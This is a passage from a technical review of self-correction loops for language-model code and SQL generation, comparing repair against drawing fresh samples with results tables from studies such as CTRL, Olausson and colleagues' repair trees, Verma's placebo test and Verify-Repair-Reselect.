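| Method | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0 | 63.3% |
| SQLFixAgent | 114 | 62 | 66.2% |
| TK-Boost | 239 | 178 | 66.7% |
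| SHARE | 228 | 117 | 69.5% |
| MAGIC | 247 | 80 | 72.7% |
| MIRA | 261 | 18 | 76.9% |

TK-Boost, which turns past corrections into feedback on parts of a query, repaired almost as many queries as MIRA but broke three others for every four it repaired. Liu and colleagues had to adapt it because its designers built it to work inside an SQL system. MAGIC, which condenses past errors into general guidelines, repaired only 14 fewer queries than MIRA but broke 62 more.

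The check in step 3 helps protect correct queries. In a test on 371 of the queries, the full method fixed 42 and broke three that had been correct. Without the check, it fixed 40 but broke 14. When the method stored past corrections whole instead of splitting them up, it fixed 29 and broke ten.

MIRA has confirmed answers to about a quarter of the questions asked of each database, so it is not purely self-correction. A new database would have no such answers. The comparison also lacks a run in which GPT-5 reviews each query with database access but no memory, so the gain of 13.6 points is partly due to a strong model correcting weaker systems. The labels for BIRD are better than usual, because Liu and colleagues used the corrected version of Mini-Dev from the audit of annotation errors. A repair is therefore less likely to count as damage just because the reference query is wrong.

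### Training a critic on the revisions it causes

Most discriminators learn to tell correct programs from wrong ones, but a critic in a correction loop must also give feedback that helps the generator. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic directly for this, using a method they called CTRL. Given a problem and a program, the critic writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and a fixed generator then revises the program. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, however convincing the critique sounds.

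Training has two stages. In the first, a model is given each program's test results and writes critiques, and the critic is trained to write the same critiques without those results. In the second, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, the generator makes a revision from each, and training favours the critiques whose revisions do better than the average for the group. If all the revisions pass or all fail, the group provides no training signal. After training, the critic receives no test results.

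On CodeContests, a set of difficult contest problems, Xie and colleagues measured both the outcome of one revision and the critic's ability to sort correct programs from wrong ones. Fixed and broken programs are shares of all problems:

| Critic | Solved | Fixed | Broken | Detection (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 61.2 |
| After the first stage | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 68.6 |
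| After both stages | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.8% | 69.1 |

The loop solved more problems only after the second stage, although nearly all of the improvement in the critic's detection came from the first. Better advice from the critic is therefore the more likely cause of the gain. Revision broke 38% of the previously correct programs after the first stage and only 11% after the second. The cause isn't certain, because F1 combines both kinds of error into one figure, and fewer false rejections could explain part of that drop.

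The crash-data study supports the same conclusion. When the judge also received definitions of the relevant columns, it caught only 24 of the 55 wrong results, up from 22. But the loop repaired eight answers and broke one, compared with two repaired and two broken without the definitions. For example, one query about motorcycles had used the column BIKEFLAG, which records bicycles. A critique that cites this definition identifies what the generator should change, unlike a bare "wrong". The gain from eight repairs against one loss is significant before correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.039), but not after.

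CTRL's advantage grew with more rounds on hard problems and was small on easy ones. After five rounds, the trained critic brought CodeContests accuracy to 16.2%, compared with 9.2% for the untrained one. On MBPP+, where 77.8% of the programs were correct from the start, the trained critic raised accuracy to 78.7%. With GPT-4o as critic, accuracy fell to 74.6%, because the revisions fixed 4.3% of the programs and broke 7.6%. CTRL's critiques also led to larger rewrites than self-critique did. Larger rewrites are reasonable when 92% of the programs are wrong, as on CodeContests, but riskier when most are right.

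Later projects changed the reward. *SCOPE* (2026) gives a critic one reward only if the revised program does better than the draft, and another for critiques that are concise and refer to the code. *SCOPE* warns that a critic trained with the second reward alone may learn to write plausible critiques that don't improve anything. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trains the generator itself to critique, and rewards correct verdicts instead of successful revisions. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on both programs and critiques scored 59.0% on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than with training on programs alone. Training only on critiques worked less well than training only on programs.

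### When a different or stronger critic helps

A critic that can solve problems the generator can't has an advantage, as Claude's reviews of GPT-5.5 show. But a weaker model can also be useful if it is trained for the job. CTRL's critic has 32 billion parameters and learned by advising a copy of the model it started from. With one revision, it raised GPT-4o from 20.6% to 23.0% on CodeContests, while GPT-4o's own critique raised it only to 21.0%. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o reached 33.4% with the trained critic and 35.4% with the same critic before training, so CTRL's training doesn't help everywhere.

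Before training their critic, Xie and colleagues tested untrained models of three sizes as generators and critics, and concluded that a critic weaker than the generator usually does harm. The evidence for this is thin. With the largest generator, the smallest critic changed nothing and the middle one improved accuracy by 30%. The percentages also seem to come from very few problems, because all the changes are multiples of a ninth, a tenth or an eleventh, which would fit generators that solved about ten problems each.

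A model can sometimes correct its own programs without a different model to judge them. In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tasks in which a program has to call several software tools in the right order. Free-form self-critique did worse than a single attempt for five of the seven. The same models improved when they first wrote a checklist from the task and the tools' documentation, then judged each program against it item by item. Average success rose from 62% for a single attempt to 86%. With one fixed checklist for every task, it reached 78%.

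To test whether GPT-4.1 was too lenient with its own programs, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them instead. Success was 86.1%, compared with 85.2% when GPT-4.1 judged itself, so a critic from another company added almost nothing when the checklist was precise. This fits an earlier finding by Tyen and colleagues, cited in *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), that models often can't find an error that they can fix once someone shows them where it is. A checklist helps by telling the model where to look.

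When LeVine and colleagues put wrong parameter names in the documentation, the checklist method did worse than its rivals. Being told that something is wrong can also mislead a model. Farrag cites a 2026 study by Mao and colleagues in which software agents damaged work already verified as correct because someone had told them it was faulty. A correction prompt that labels every query "buggy" risks causing the same mistake.

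## Correction guided by test results, compared with drawing more samples

When a task comes with tests, a correction loop can run them to detect wrong programs instead of relying on a model's judgment, although weak tests let some wrong programs through. When a program fails a test, the model has to work out why and rewrite it.

Almost any loop that corrects programs using test results solves more problems than a single attempt, because it makes more attempts. The useful comparison is with a system that uses the same budget to draw fresh samples and runs the same tests on them. If the tests catch every wrong program and the first program for a problem has failed, repair is the better next step when $r > p$, where $r$ is the probability that a repair is correct for that problem and $p$ is the probability that a fresh sample is.

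The average $p$ for a whole benchmark overstates how often a second sample would solve a failed question, because failures come mostly from hard problems. In the earlier example, half the questions have $p = 0.9$ and the other half 0.3, so the average is 0.6. But a second sample solves only 37.5% of the questions whose first program failed, and repair has to beat that rate.

### The repair tree

The equal-budget comparison goes back to Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* Their procedure runs as follows:

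1. The generator writes $n_p$ first drafts.
2. The system runs every draft on the tests. If one passes, it stops.
3. For each failed draft, a model reads the error message and explains what is wrong with the program.
4. The generator writes a new program from each explanation, and the system tests these as well.

The drafts, explanations and repairs form a tree that branches out from the task. If each draft gets $n_{fr}$ pairs of an explanation and a repair, the tree contains

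$$n_p + n_p\,n_{fr}$$

programs, and the fair opponent is the same number of fresh samples. Ten drafts with one repair each make 20 programs, and two drafts with ten repairs each make 22. Both sides are charged for their full allowance, even if an early program passes.

Olausson and colleagues tested Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of Python problems at three levels of difficulty. Generating new trees for every setting would have taken too much computation, so they generated one very large tree per task and drew 1,000 random smaller trees from it for each setting.

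For GPT-4 on APPS, ten drafts with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many tasks as 20 fresh samples, but two drafts with ten repairs each solved 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh samples. The total number of programs was nearly the same, so whether repair helped depended on how the budget was divided between drafts and repairs. The best setting solved 8% more tasks than fresh sampling. This gain is relative, so if fresh samples solved 50% of the tasks, the best setting would solve 54%.

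More drafts helped all the models, but more repairs per draft usually didn't help enough to justify the extra computation. If there are only two drafts and both use the wrong algorithm, all 20 repairs start from a program that needs a different algorithm. Ten drafts are more likely to include one that needs only a small fix.

The other results varied. Code Llama gained up to 10% on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained at most 3% there, where it already solved nearly everything, and on APPS it gained slightly only with the largest numbers of drafts. But on the hardest APPS problems GPT-3.5 gained up to 34%, whereas Code Llama benefited less from repair as problems got harder. Olausson and colleagues could not predict when repair would help, because $r$ and $p$ tend to rise together. When a problem is easy, a failed program is easier to repair, but a new attempt is also more likely to succeed.

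### How much depends on the diagnosis

Olausson and colleagues suspected that the model's explanations of its own failures limited self-repair, so they had a stronger model write the explanations. When GPT-3.5 explained Code Llama's failures on HumanEval, the share of repairs that passed rose from 9.1% to 20.1%, and with GPT-4's explanations it reached 39.3%. On APPS, GPT-4's explanations raised GPT-3.5's share from 4.7% to 11.5%. Repair with a stronger model's explanations beat both fresh sampling and self-repair at every budget they tried.

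This is good evidence that diagnosis limits repair, but not that combining the weaker model with GPT-4's explanations is worthwhile. The main count includes only programs, so it leaves out those explanations, and the baseline is the weaker model sampling alone. Someone with access to GPT-4 could also ask it to write the program.

The researchers then compared GPT-4's explanations with those of 16 people, 15 of them graduate students. They took 40 failed GPT-4 programs, collected two human explanations and two GPT-4 explanations for each, and had GPT-4 write 25 repairs from every explanation. The share of repairs that passed was:

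| Task level | GPT-4's explanation | Human explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Repair succeeded 1.58 times as often with human explanations as with GPT-4's own. GPT-4 wrote the code in both cases, so the difference comes from the explanations. Of the 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's were judged obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the human ones. The people also proposed large changes somewhat more often, and they sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

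GPT-4 can misdiagnose a bug even when it is shown a failing test. In one example, the task was to name the candidate with the most votes and to print "Runoff!" if there was a tie. The program named a winner only if someone had more than half of the votes. In the failing test, the leading candidate had 4 votes out of 11. GPT-4 explained that the program should require *at least* half instead of *more than* half, but 4 is less than half of 11, so the program would still have printed "Runoff!".

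The human study was small, and 14 of its 20 tasks were introductory. Participants could see GPT-4's two explanations before writing their own, and nobody recorded how long they took. The study therefore measures how much better a diagnosis can be, but not whether human help is worth the time it takes.

### Programs, tokens and waiting time

The two methods can be compared at an equal number of programs, but also at equal tokens or equal time. A repair uses more tokens than a fresh sample, because the model has to read the failed program and the error message and often writes an explanation too. A repair also can't start until the previous program has failed, while fresh samples can all be generated at the same time.

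Here is an invented example. The problem statement has 200 tokens, a program 300, an error message 100 and an explanation 150. One system draws five fresh samples, and the other makes one draft and four successive repairs, all of which fail until the last:

| | Five fresh samples | One draft, four repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 5 | 5 |
| Tokens read and written | 2,500 | 4,700 |
| Tokens written one after another | 300 | 2,100 |

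With 4,700 tokens, the first system could have drawn nine samples instead of five. If the first system runs its samples in parallel, the second system's user waits about seven times as long. But if the first repair had worked, the chain would have stopped after 1,550 tokens.

Olausson and colleagues repeated their experiments with the budget measured in tokens. In one version, the system wrote all the drafts at once and then all the repairs. In the other, it worked on one program at a time and stopped at the first success, as a person using a chat assistant would. The overall pattern stayed the same, but repair looked somewhat worse in the second version, especially where single attempts already succeeded often. Fresh sampling uses far fewer tokens on easy problems when it can stop early.

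Which method looks best can also depend on whether revisions or output tokens are counted. *Make Every Expansion Count* (Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for deciding which of several proposed edits to try next, using 5,001 faulty programs that some sequence of edits could fix. Of the existing rules, AB-MCTS needed the fewest revisions, but REx used the fewest output tokens. The paper's own rule, a small model that reads the test output and the proposed edit, needed 21% fewer revisions than AB-MCTS and 12% fewer tokens than REx. Its advantage was much smaller when it was used with eleven other repair models. With a limit of 16 revisions, it solved 84.8% of the problems, compared with 83.8% for REx.

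### Newer models on easy benchmarks

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at each problem. After each failure, the model received its program and the error message and wrote a new version. The share of problems solved rose by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 points on a cleaned-up set of 257 MBPP problems. At least three quarters of the gain came from the first two repairs.

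These are gains over a single attempt. For four of the models, Arimbur also compared the loop with five fresh samples on HumanEval, counting a problem as solved if any of the five passed:

| Model | Repair | Five fresh samples | Tokens, repair | Tokens, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
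| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Repair did better than drawing more samples for two models, equally well for one and worse for the smallest. It always used fewer tokens. Arimbur concludes that repair becomes the better choice as models get stronger.

The differences in accuracy are only four to six problems out of 164. In another experiment, Llama 3.3 70B's first attempts solved between 81.1% and 84.1% of the problems in different runs, although the request was the same and the model was supposed to give the same answer every time. This 3-point range is larger than the 2.4 points by which repair beat fresh sampling for that model.

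The repair loop saved tokens largely because it stopped as soon as a program passed, while the fresh-sample system drew all five programs for every problem. With Llama 3.3 70B, the repair loop generated 236 programs and the fresh-sample system generated 820. Each program in the repair loop used about 475 tokens, compared with about 280 for each fresh sample. If fresh sampling had also stopped at the first success, it would have used roughly 70,000 tokens, fewer than the 112,000 for repair.

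The comparison has further problems. The tests that guided the repairs also determined the grade. Fresh sampling used the same tests to pick a winner, but only the repair prompt included information from them. The repairs also always used the most likely output (temperature 0), while the fresh samples were random (temperature 0.8), so the experiment compares two decoding methods as well as two uses of the budget.

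Third, some repairs may have fixed the format of the output rather than the program. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 solved only 75.0% of the problems at the first attempt, down from 87.8% with it off, because pieces of its reasoning got mixed into the code. Repair then added 14.0 points instead of 4.9, but final accuracy was still lower (89.0% against 92.7%). Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gain on HumanEval, also had reasoning mixed into its code. This problem affects the gains over a single attempt more than the comparison with fresh samples, which used Qwen3 with reasoning off and didn't include the Gemini models.

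The comparison may also underestimate repair, because it used a very simple repair prompt. When Arimbur asked Llama 3.3 70B to reason about the cause of the error before rewriting the program, two repair attempts added 12.2 points instead of 6.7.

### A placebo for test feedback

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, removed the difference in temperature and compared prompts with increasing amounts of feedback. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted the 378 tasks of MBPP+. When the first program failed, the model got up to eight more attempts at temperature 0.8, with one of four prompts. The first prompt was the original task alone. The second added the failed program and a notice that it was wrong, which served as a placebo. The third also included the failing input and the expected output, and the fourth also asked for a written diagnosis.

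| Prompt for each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| With failed program and notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| With failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| With test output and written diagnosis | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Seeing the failed program made the two smaller models' results worse, and adding the test output gave no statistically detectable improvement over a bare notice of failure. At 7 billion parameters, the four prompts performed about equally well, but the written diagnosis used 2.5 times as many tokens as fresh sampling. Comparing the 1.5B model's repairs only with its first attempts would have suggested a 12.2-point gain from test feedback.

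Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, meaning that the model stays close to the failed program it is shown. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of the retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when it contained only the task. Prompt length didn't seem to be the cause, because adding two solved programs from other tasks had no significant effect on first attempts. Two DeepSeek-Coder models showed the same pattern, with a large penalty for the weaker model and a small penalty for the stronger. Across six configurations, the penalty was smaller when the model's first attempts were better. A strong model's failed program is probably closer to a correct one, so staying near it does less damage.

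The finding that test output hardly matters may not hold elsewhere. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) reports that test feedback gave the highest rate of successful repairs overall and on the CoderEval benchmark. Simple feedback came close overall and did slightly better on HumanEval. The study didn't compare correction with drawing new samples, so its results rank kinds of feedback but don't show whether any of them uses tokens better than new samples would.

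A model can benefit from information about a failure without revising its earlier patches. *DynaFix* (2025) reports that details of how the faulty program ran helped GPT-4o substantially, even when the model wrote every patch independently. The experiment covered 255 bugs in Java programs, with at most 35 patches per bug.

### Training a small model to repair

Models can also learn to repair. van der Vleuten (2023), in *Dr. Boot*, trained CodeT5, a small model with 770 million parameters, on its own correct programs, a method called bootstrapping. Some versions also learned from successful repairs. At test time, the model wrote five programs for each MBPP problem and got one chance to repair each of those that failed an example test. Since this makes at most ten programs, van der Vleuten compared it with ten fresh samples:

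| Training | Five programs, with repairs | Ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions only | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Own correct programs | 27.3% | 32.3% |
| Also repairs, told only that the program failed | 35.3% | 35.1% |
| Also repairs, shown the error | 34.8% | 35.7% |

Drawing fresh samples scored five points higher than repair when the model had not been trained in repair, and about the same when it had. The training also raised the share of correct first attempts from 11% to about 13%, so it could benefit even someone who never uses repair. On APPS, where the model solved fewer than 3% of the problems in every condition, the two uses of the budget again differed little.

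van der Vleuten found similar ties in published results for an earlier system, Self-Edit, and concluded that the weakness of repair was not specific to CodeT5. That holds for the three models he names. For the other three fine-tuned models in the same table, five programs with repairs did better than ten fresh samples, so the evidence from Self-Edit is mixed.

### When the final tests are hidden

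In most of these experiments, the loop used the same tests as the grader. Users more often have a few example tests and want a program that also works on other inputs. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) used a measure that suits this case. The system may generate $k$ programs but submit only $n$, chosen with the public tests. It succeeds if at least one submission passes the hidden tests.

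With three programs and one submission, the results on CodeContests were:

| Model | Three fresh samples | Up to three rounds | Fresh samples, reasoning prompt | Rounds, reasoning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 23.1% | 29.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.3% | 29.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.9% | 35.4% | 31.8% | 40.1% |

Plain repair did worse than fresh samples for GPT-4o and about two points better for the Llama models. Repair with reasoning prompts did better than fresh samples for all three models, even when the fresh samples also had a reasoning prompt. But the budget counts programs, not tokens, so it doesn't include the extra tokens used for reasoning.

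Zheng and colleagues also found that long chains of corrections use a budget inefficiently. With Llama 3.1 70B and a budget of 100 programs and ten submissions, chains of at most three programs worked best. More detailed test feedback didn't reliably help, and at large budgets it lowered accuracy because it made the revised programs less varied.

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) examined this loss of variety more closely. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 167 LiveCodeBench problems, 74 of them hard. To choose among independent samples, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write up to 12 extra tests per problem, modelled on the public ones, and selected the program that passed the most public and generated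 tests.

In sequential revision, the model received either its latest program or all its earlier ones, then wrote a new one. In some runs the prompt included errors from the public tests, and in others it only asked for a new answer or a self-check. Independent sampling did better than sequential revision for all three models when both methods produced the same number of programs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the advantage was largest on hard problems.

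### Three explanations for the gap

Independent sampling ends by selecting one program, while sequential revision normally returns its last, which may be worse than an earlier one. So Gu and colleagues first applied the same selection to both. This recovered correct programs that a later revision had broken, which narrowed the gap, especially for the smaller models, but didn't close it. When they selected with the hidden tests as well, which gives nearly perfect selection, the gap grew, which means the independent programs contained correct solutions for more problems.

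The results did not support the second possible explanation, that revision suffers from long prompts. Independent sampling still did better when the revision prompt contained only the latest program, which made it about as short as the original prompt. The researchers also put unrelated code in front of the problem. With 32,000 tokens of this code, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2% of the problems with a single program, compared with 62.2% without any. The share of problems solved by at least one of eight programs was 77.8% in both cases.

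That left exploration. With earlier solutions in view, the models reasoned much less before answering and often changed little. On one problem, the fifth, seventh and eighth programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro were identical, although each had failed the same public test. To measure this on all the problems, Gu and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity between programs for one problem was:

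| Model | Independent samples | Revisions of the latest program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.877 | 0.963 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.839 | 0.902 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 0.854 | 0.947 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.813 | 0.878 |

A second embedding model gave smaller differences in the same direction. Similarity alone doesn't prove that revision explores too little, because a chain needs no further changes once it reaches a correct program. A more convincing experiment showed that revision can improve the next program while making a whole set of programs less useful. The researchers put earlier solutions in the prompt and then drew several new programs independently. The earlier solutions made a single new program more likely to be correct, but a set of several programs covered more problems when the prompt didn't include them.

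The comparison gives both methods the same number of programs, but not the same number of tokens. The models reasoned less during revision, so a sequential chain probably used less computation than the same number of independent samples. With equal tokens, the chain could have run for more rounds, but this might not have helped the two smaller models, which gained little from further rounds.

### Why the two studies disagree

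Arimbur found that repair matched or beat fresh samples for three models out of four, whereas Gu and colleagues found that fresh samples did better throughout. Differences in the tests probably explain much of this disagreement. Arimbur's loop received a failure from the grading tests after every wrong program. In the runs by Gu and colleagues that used test errors, the loop received errors only from the public tests, so it received no error for a wrong program that passed them.

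Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by also showing the model its errors on the hidden tests. Sequential revision then caught up with independent sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter model. On hard problems, independent sampling still did as well or better. A deployed system doesn't have access to hidden tests, so this result is more useful for explaining the disagreement than as evidence for using repair.

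The difficulty of the problems is another likely reason. The four models in Arimbur's comparison solved 67% to 88% of HumanEval at the first attempt, and many of the remaining failures were small mistakes. The loops repaired about 77% of undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of programs that ran and gave a wrong answer. Hard contest problems more often need a different algorithm, and a model that stays close to its first program is unlikely to find one.

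For example, in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 made ten attempts at a LeetCode problem and exceeded the time limit every time, while passing more than 99% of the tests. The program was almost right by that measure, but its method was too slow. Across the paper's experiments, the next program passed more tests after about a third of wrong answers, but after only about a fifth of time-limit errors.

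The studies also used different kinds of models. Gu and colleagues used reasoning models, which check and revise their work at length before giving a first answer. The remaining failures may be ones that such checking can't fix, while a fresh sample restarts the whole process from a different point. Arimbur's four models answered without long reasoning, so the loop gave them their first chance to revise their answers.

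Reasoning models may still be good at using feedback. Zhang and Kothari gave four models up to ten attempts at 32 LeetCode problems, with feedback from the site's own tests. The two reasoning models kept improving over the rounds, while the other two soon levelled off. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 in an earlier single attempt and solved 68.8% of them within ten attempts in one run. But the researchers had chosen these problems because models had failed them, so new attempts without feedback would probably have solved some. The study didn't measure how many, because it drew no fresh samples for comparison.

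Arimbur counted a set of five fresh samples as a success if any of them was correct, which amounts to perfect selection, while Gu and colleagues had to choose one program with imperfect tests. This should have favored sampling in Arimbur's experiment, but repair still kept up. Nobody has varied difficulty, tests and model type separately, so we can't say how much each contributes to the difference between the studies' results.

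### Feedback that adds something new

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (November 2026) found that repair beat fresh samples for agents that act by writing programs. After a failure, the system reset the scene and the agent tried again with short guidance in its prompt. Within five retries, the agent recovered from 85.3% of 252 failures with this guidance, compared with 68.3% for fresh samples (a difference of 17.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 to 24.2). The advantage was still about 15 points when both methods had the same number of tokens, so the extra tokens needed to read the guidance don't cancel it.

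The guidance seems to have helped by supplying something useful about the task that the original prompt lacked or didn't make clear. The benefit may not have come from diagnosing the particular failure, since a fixed template for the task worked about as well, and so did guidance meant for a different kind of failure. Repeating rules already in the prompt did not reproduce the gain. If this explanation is right, fresh samples drawn with the same guidance from the start might do just as well, and a fair test would have to include them.

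### Dividing the budget

A system can combine correction with drawing more samples. Olausson and colleagues got their best results from many drafts with one repair each, and Zheng and colleagues from many short chains. Newer search methods decide at every step whether to write a new draft or revise an old one. *Wider or Deeper?* (2025) reports that one such method, AB-MCTS, solved more CodeContests problems than repeated sampling with the same number of programs. With GPT-4o, all its variants outperformed repeated sampling at most budgets, including the largest, 128 programs.

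Allowing new drafts throughout the search may matter most on hard problems. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) describes a search that always allows them. When the researchers let poor early scores block new drafts, accuracy fell from 46.2% to 45.2% on LiveCodeBench and from 19.1% to 17.1% on its hard problems. These differences could be chance, since each setting had only three runs, with a spread of up to 2.5 points between them. Still, the drop is consistent with the earlier evidence that a search confined to its first few programs misses solutions.

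## Combining selection with repair

A system that mixes drafts and repairs can choose which program to return by treating each repair as an extra candidate. It samples a pool, picks a winner, repairs some of the programs, and then selects again with the original winner still among the candidates. Unlike reranking alone, this can return a correct program when the first pool has none. A bad repair does harm only if the discriminator ranks it above the original winner.

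### What keeping the winner protects

Suppose the winner of the first selection is correct with probability $w$, and the system makes one repaired version of it. As before, $r$ is the chance that a revision fixes a wrong program, $d$ the chance that it breaks a correct one, and $a$ the discriminator's accuracy on pairs. If the repaired version always replaces the winner, accuracy changes by $(1-w)r - wd$. If the discriminator chooses between the two, it changes by

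$$(1-w)\,r\,a - w\,d\,(1-a).$$

With $r = 0.3$, $d = 0.2$ and $a = 0.8$, the change in percentage points is:

| Chance that the winner is correct | Repair always replaces it | Discriminator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0 | +7.2 |
| 90% | −15.0 | −1.2 |

Keeping the winner avoids most of the accuracy loss in the second row, but accuracy still falls because correct winners that could be lost outnumber wrong ones that could be fixed by nine to one. In practice, $a$ also depends on which program is correct. The discriminator has already ranked the winner first, so it will probably still rank a correct winner above the repair. But a wrong winner is likely to be a program that the discriminator scores too highly, so it may rank a good repair below that program.

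The faulty revision of the INTERSECT query, which added Savannah to the result, shows how the protection can fail. With both queries in the pool, the discriminator could reject the revision because of the extra name and keep the original. But if it also treats names as non-unique, as the critique did, it may prefer the revision for the same reason the generator wrote it.

The protection is stronger when the choice is based on tests. *ChipArc* (2026), a system that writes and repairs chip designs, generates five candidates and keeps the best one. After each repair, it uses its checks to decide whether to accept the new version or revert to the best so far, so a harmful repair is accepted only if the checks miss the damage. It may briefly explore a rejected version in a side branch, in case a second edit turns it into an improvement. If the whole attempt fails, it starts again with five new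 candidates and no record of the first attempt, which avoids the anchoring on failed programs that Verma measured.

### Verify-Repair-Reselect

Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, use a language model for the choice as well as for the repairs. Their method, Verify-Repair-Reselect (VRR), starts from five programs per problem:

1. Before seeing any program, the model draws up criteria. Three hard criteria apply to every coding problem: the program follows the specification, it computes the right result even in edge cases, and it shows no visible error, such as a failed public test or a hopelessly slow algorithm. The model adds soft criteria for the particular problem, which count only when two programs are nearly tied.
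2. For each program and criterion, the model answers "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown" and must cite evidence, such as a passage of code or a test result. The system turns the probabilities of these answers into a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores for the hard criteria. It spends further judgements where they could change the ranking, and then has the model compare the top two programs in both orders.
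3. Repair starts only if no program scores at least 0.5, or if three or more verdicts on hard criteria are "unknown". Otherwise the system returns the winner.
4. The model writes three new programs: a repair of the winner, a repair of the runner-up, and a solution that takes a new approach. The prompts include the problems found in step 2, but describe them as hypotheses to check.
5. The system discards any new program that doesn't compile, fails a public test, or duplicates an earlier candidate.
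6. The model selects among the survivors and the original winner, using the same criteria as before.

The score is a product, so a program rated 0.79 on each of three criteria scores 0.49 and triggers repair, even though it looks fairly good on every one. If the model confidently overrates a program, the system returns it without repair.

The last selection leaves out the other four programs from the first pool. If the runner-up was correct and the winner wrong, the runner-up can come back only in a changed form. If the model correctly decides that it needs no repair and returns it unchanged, step 5 removes it as a duplicate.

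### Results against selection alone

Tomihari and Ichikawa compared VRR with LLM-as-a-Verifier, the method by Kwok and colleagues that averages over a 20-point rating scale. Both methods received the same five programs for each problem. A single model, either Gemma 4 31B or Qwen3-32B, generated, judged and repaired the programs with its long reasoning mode switched off.

| Benchmark | Model | First program | Selection alone | VRR | Change in problems solved |
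|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Gemma | 83.22% | 87.58% | 88.91% | +14 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen | 78.10% | 78.58% | 79.53% | +10 |
| HumanEval+ | Gemma | 95.12% | 95.73% | 95.12% | −1 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen | 82.93% | 84.76% | 85.37% | +1 |
| MBPP+ | Gemma | 82.01% | 81.75% | 83.07% | +5 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen | 75.40% | 76.46% | 76.19% | −1 |

VRR did better in four of the six comparisons, but only its gains on LiveCodeBench, 14 and 10 problems out of 1,055, were more than a handful. The researchers ran each setting once and don't claim statistical significance.

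On LiveCodeBench, VRR recovered 18 of the 117 Gemma pools that contained no correct program, and 7 of the 215 such Qwen pools.

For Gemma, these 18 recoveries exceed the net gain of 14 problems. Its original pools contained a correct program for 938 problems, and selection alone had already solved 924 of them, so a perfect selector could have added at most 14. VRR solved 920 of the 938, four fewer than selection alone, plus the 18 it recovered. For Qwen, seven of the ten additional problems were recoveries and three came from better choices. In one case, all five of Qwen's original programs were correct, but the model chose a faulty new program over the original winner, which was still in the final pool.

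One recovery involved merging neighbouring numbers in a list, where a number can merge into its right-hand neighbour if it is no larger than that neighbour. For the list 2, 3, 7, 9, 3, the largest possible value is 21. All five programs merged from left to right and got stuck at 12, which is too large to merge into 9. The repaired program worked from right to left, merging 7 into 9 first, and reached 21. Since five independent samples had made the same mistake, a sixth would plausibly have made it too. But the mistake was easy to detect, because every program failed one of the two public tests.

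### Would three more samples have done as well?

Tomihari and Ichikawa did not compare VRR with a larger pool or remove VRR's parts one at a time, but their figures allow a rough estimate of what a larger pool would achieve. With Gemma, going from one program to five cut the share of problems without a correct program from 16.8% to 11.1%. If that share keeps falling as the same power of the pool size, three more samples would add a correct program to about 13 of the 117 failed pools. For Qwen, the estimate is four or five of the 215. VRR recovered 18 pools with Gemma and seven with Qwen. It also had to select the new programs, whereas the estimate assumes perfect selection.

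This slightly favours repair, but a line through two points is weak evidence, and the new programs had other advantages. The model could write up to 8,192 tokens for each new program, compared with 4,096 for each original. The repair prompt also included an instruction to check edge cases and running time before coding. Fresh samples with the same limit and instruction might have done as well.

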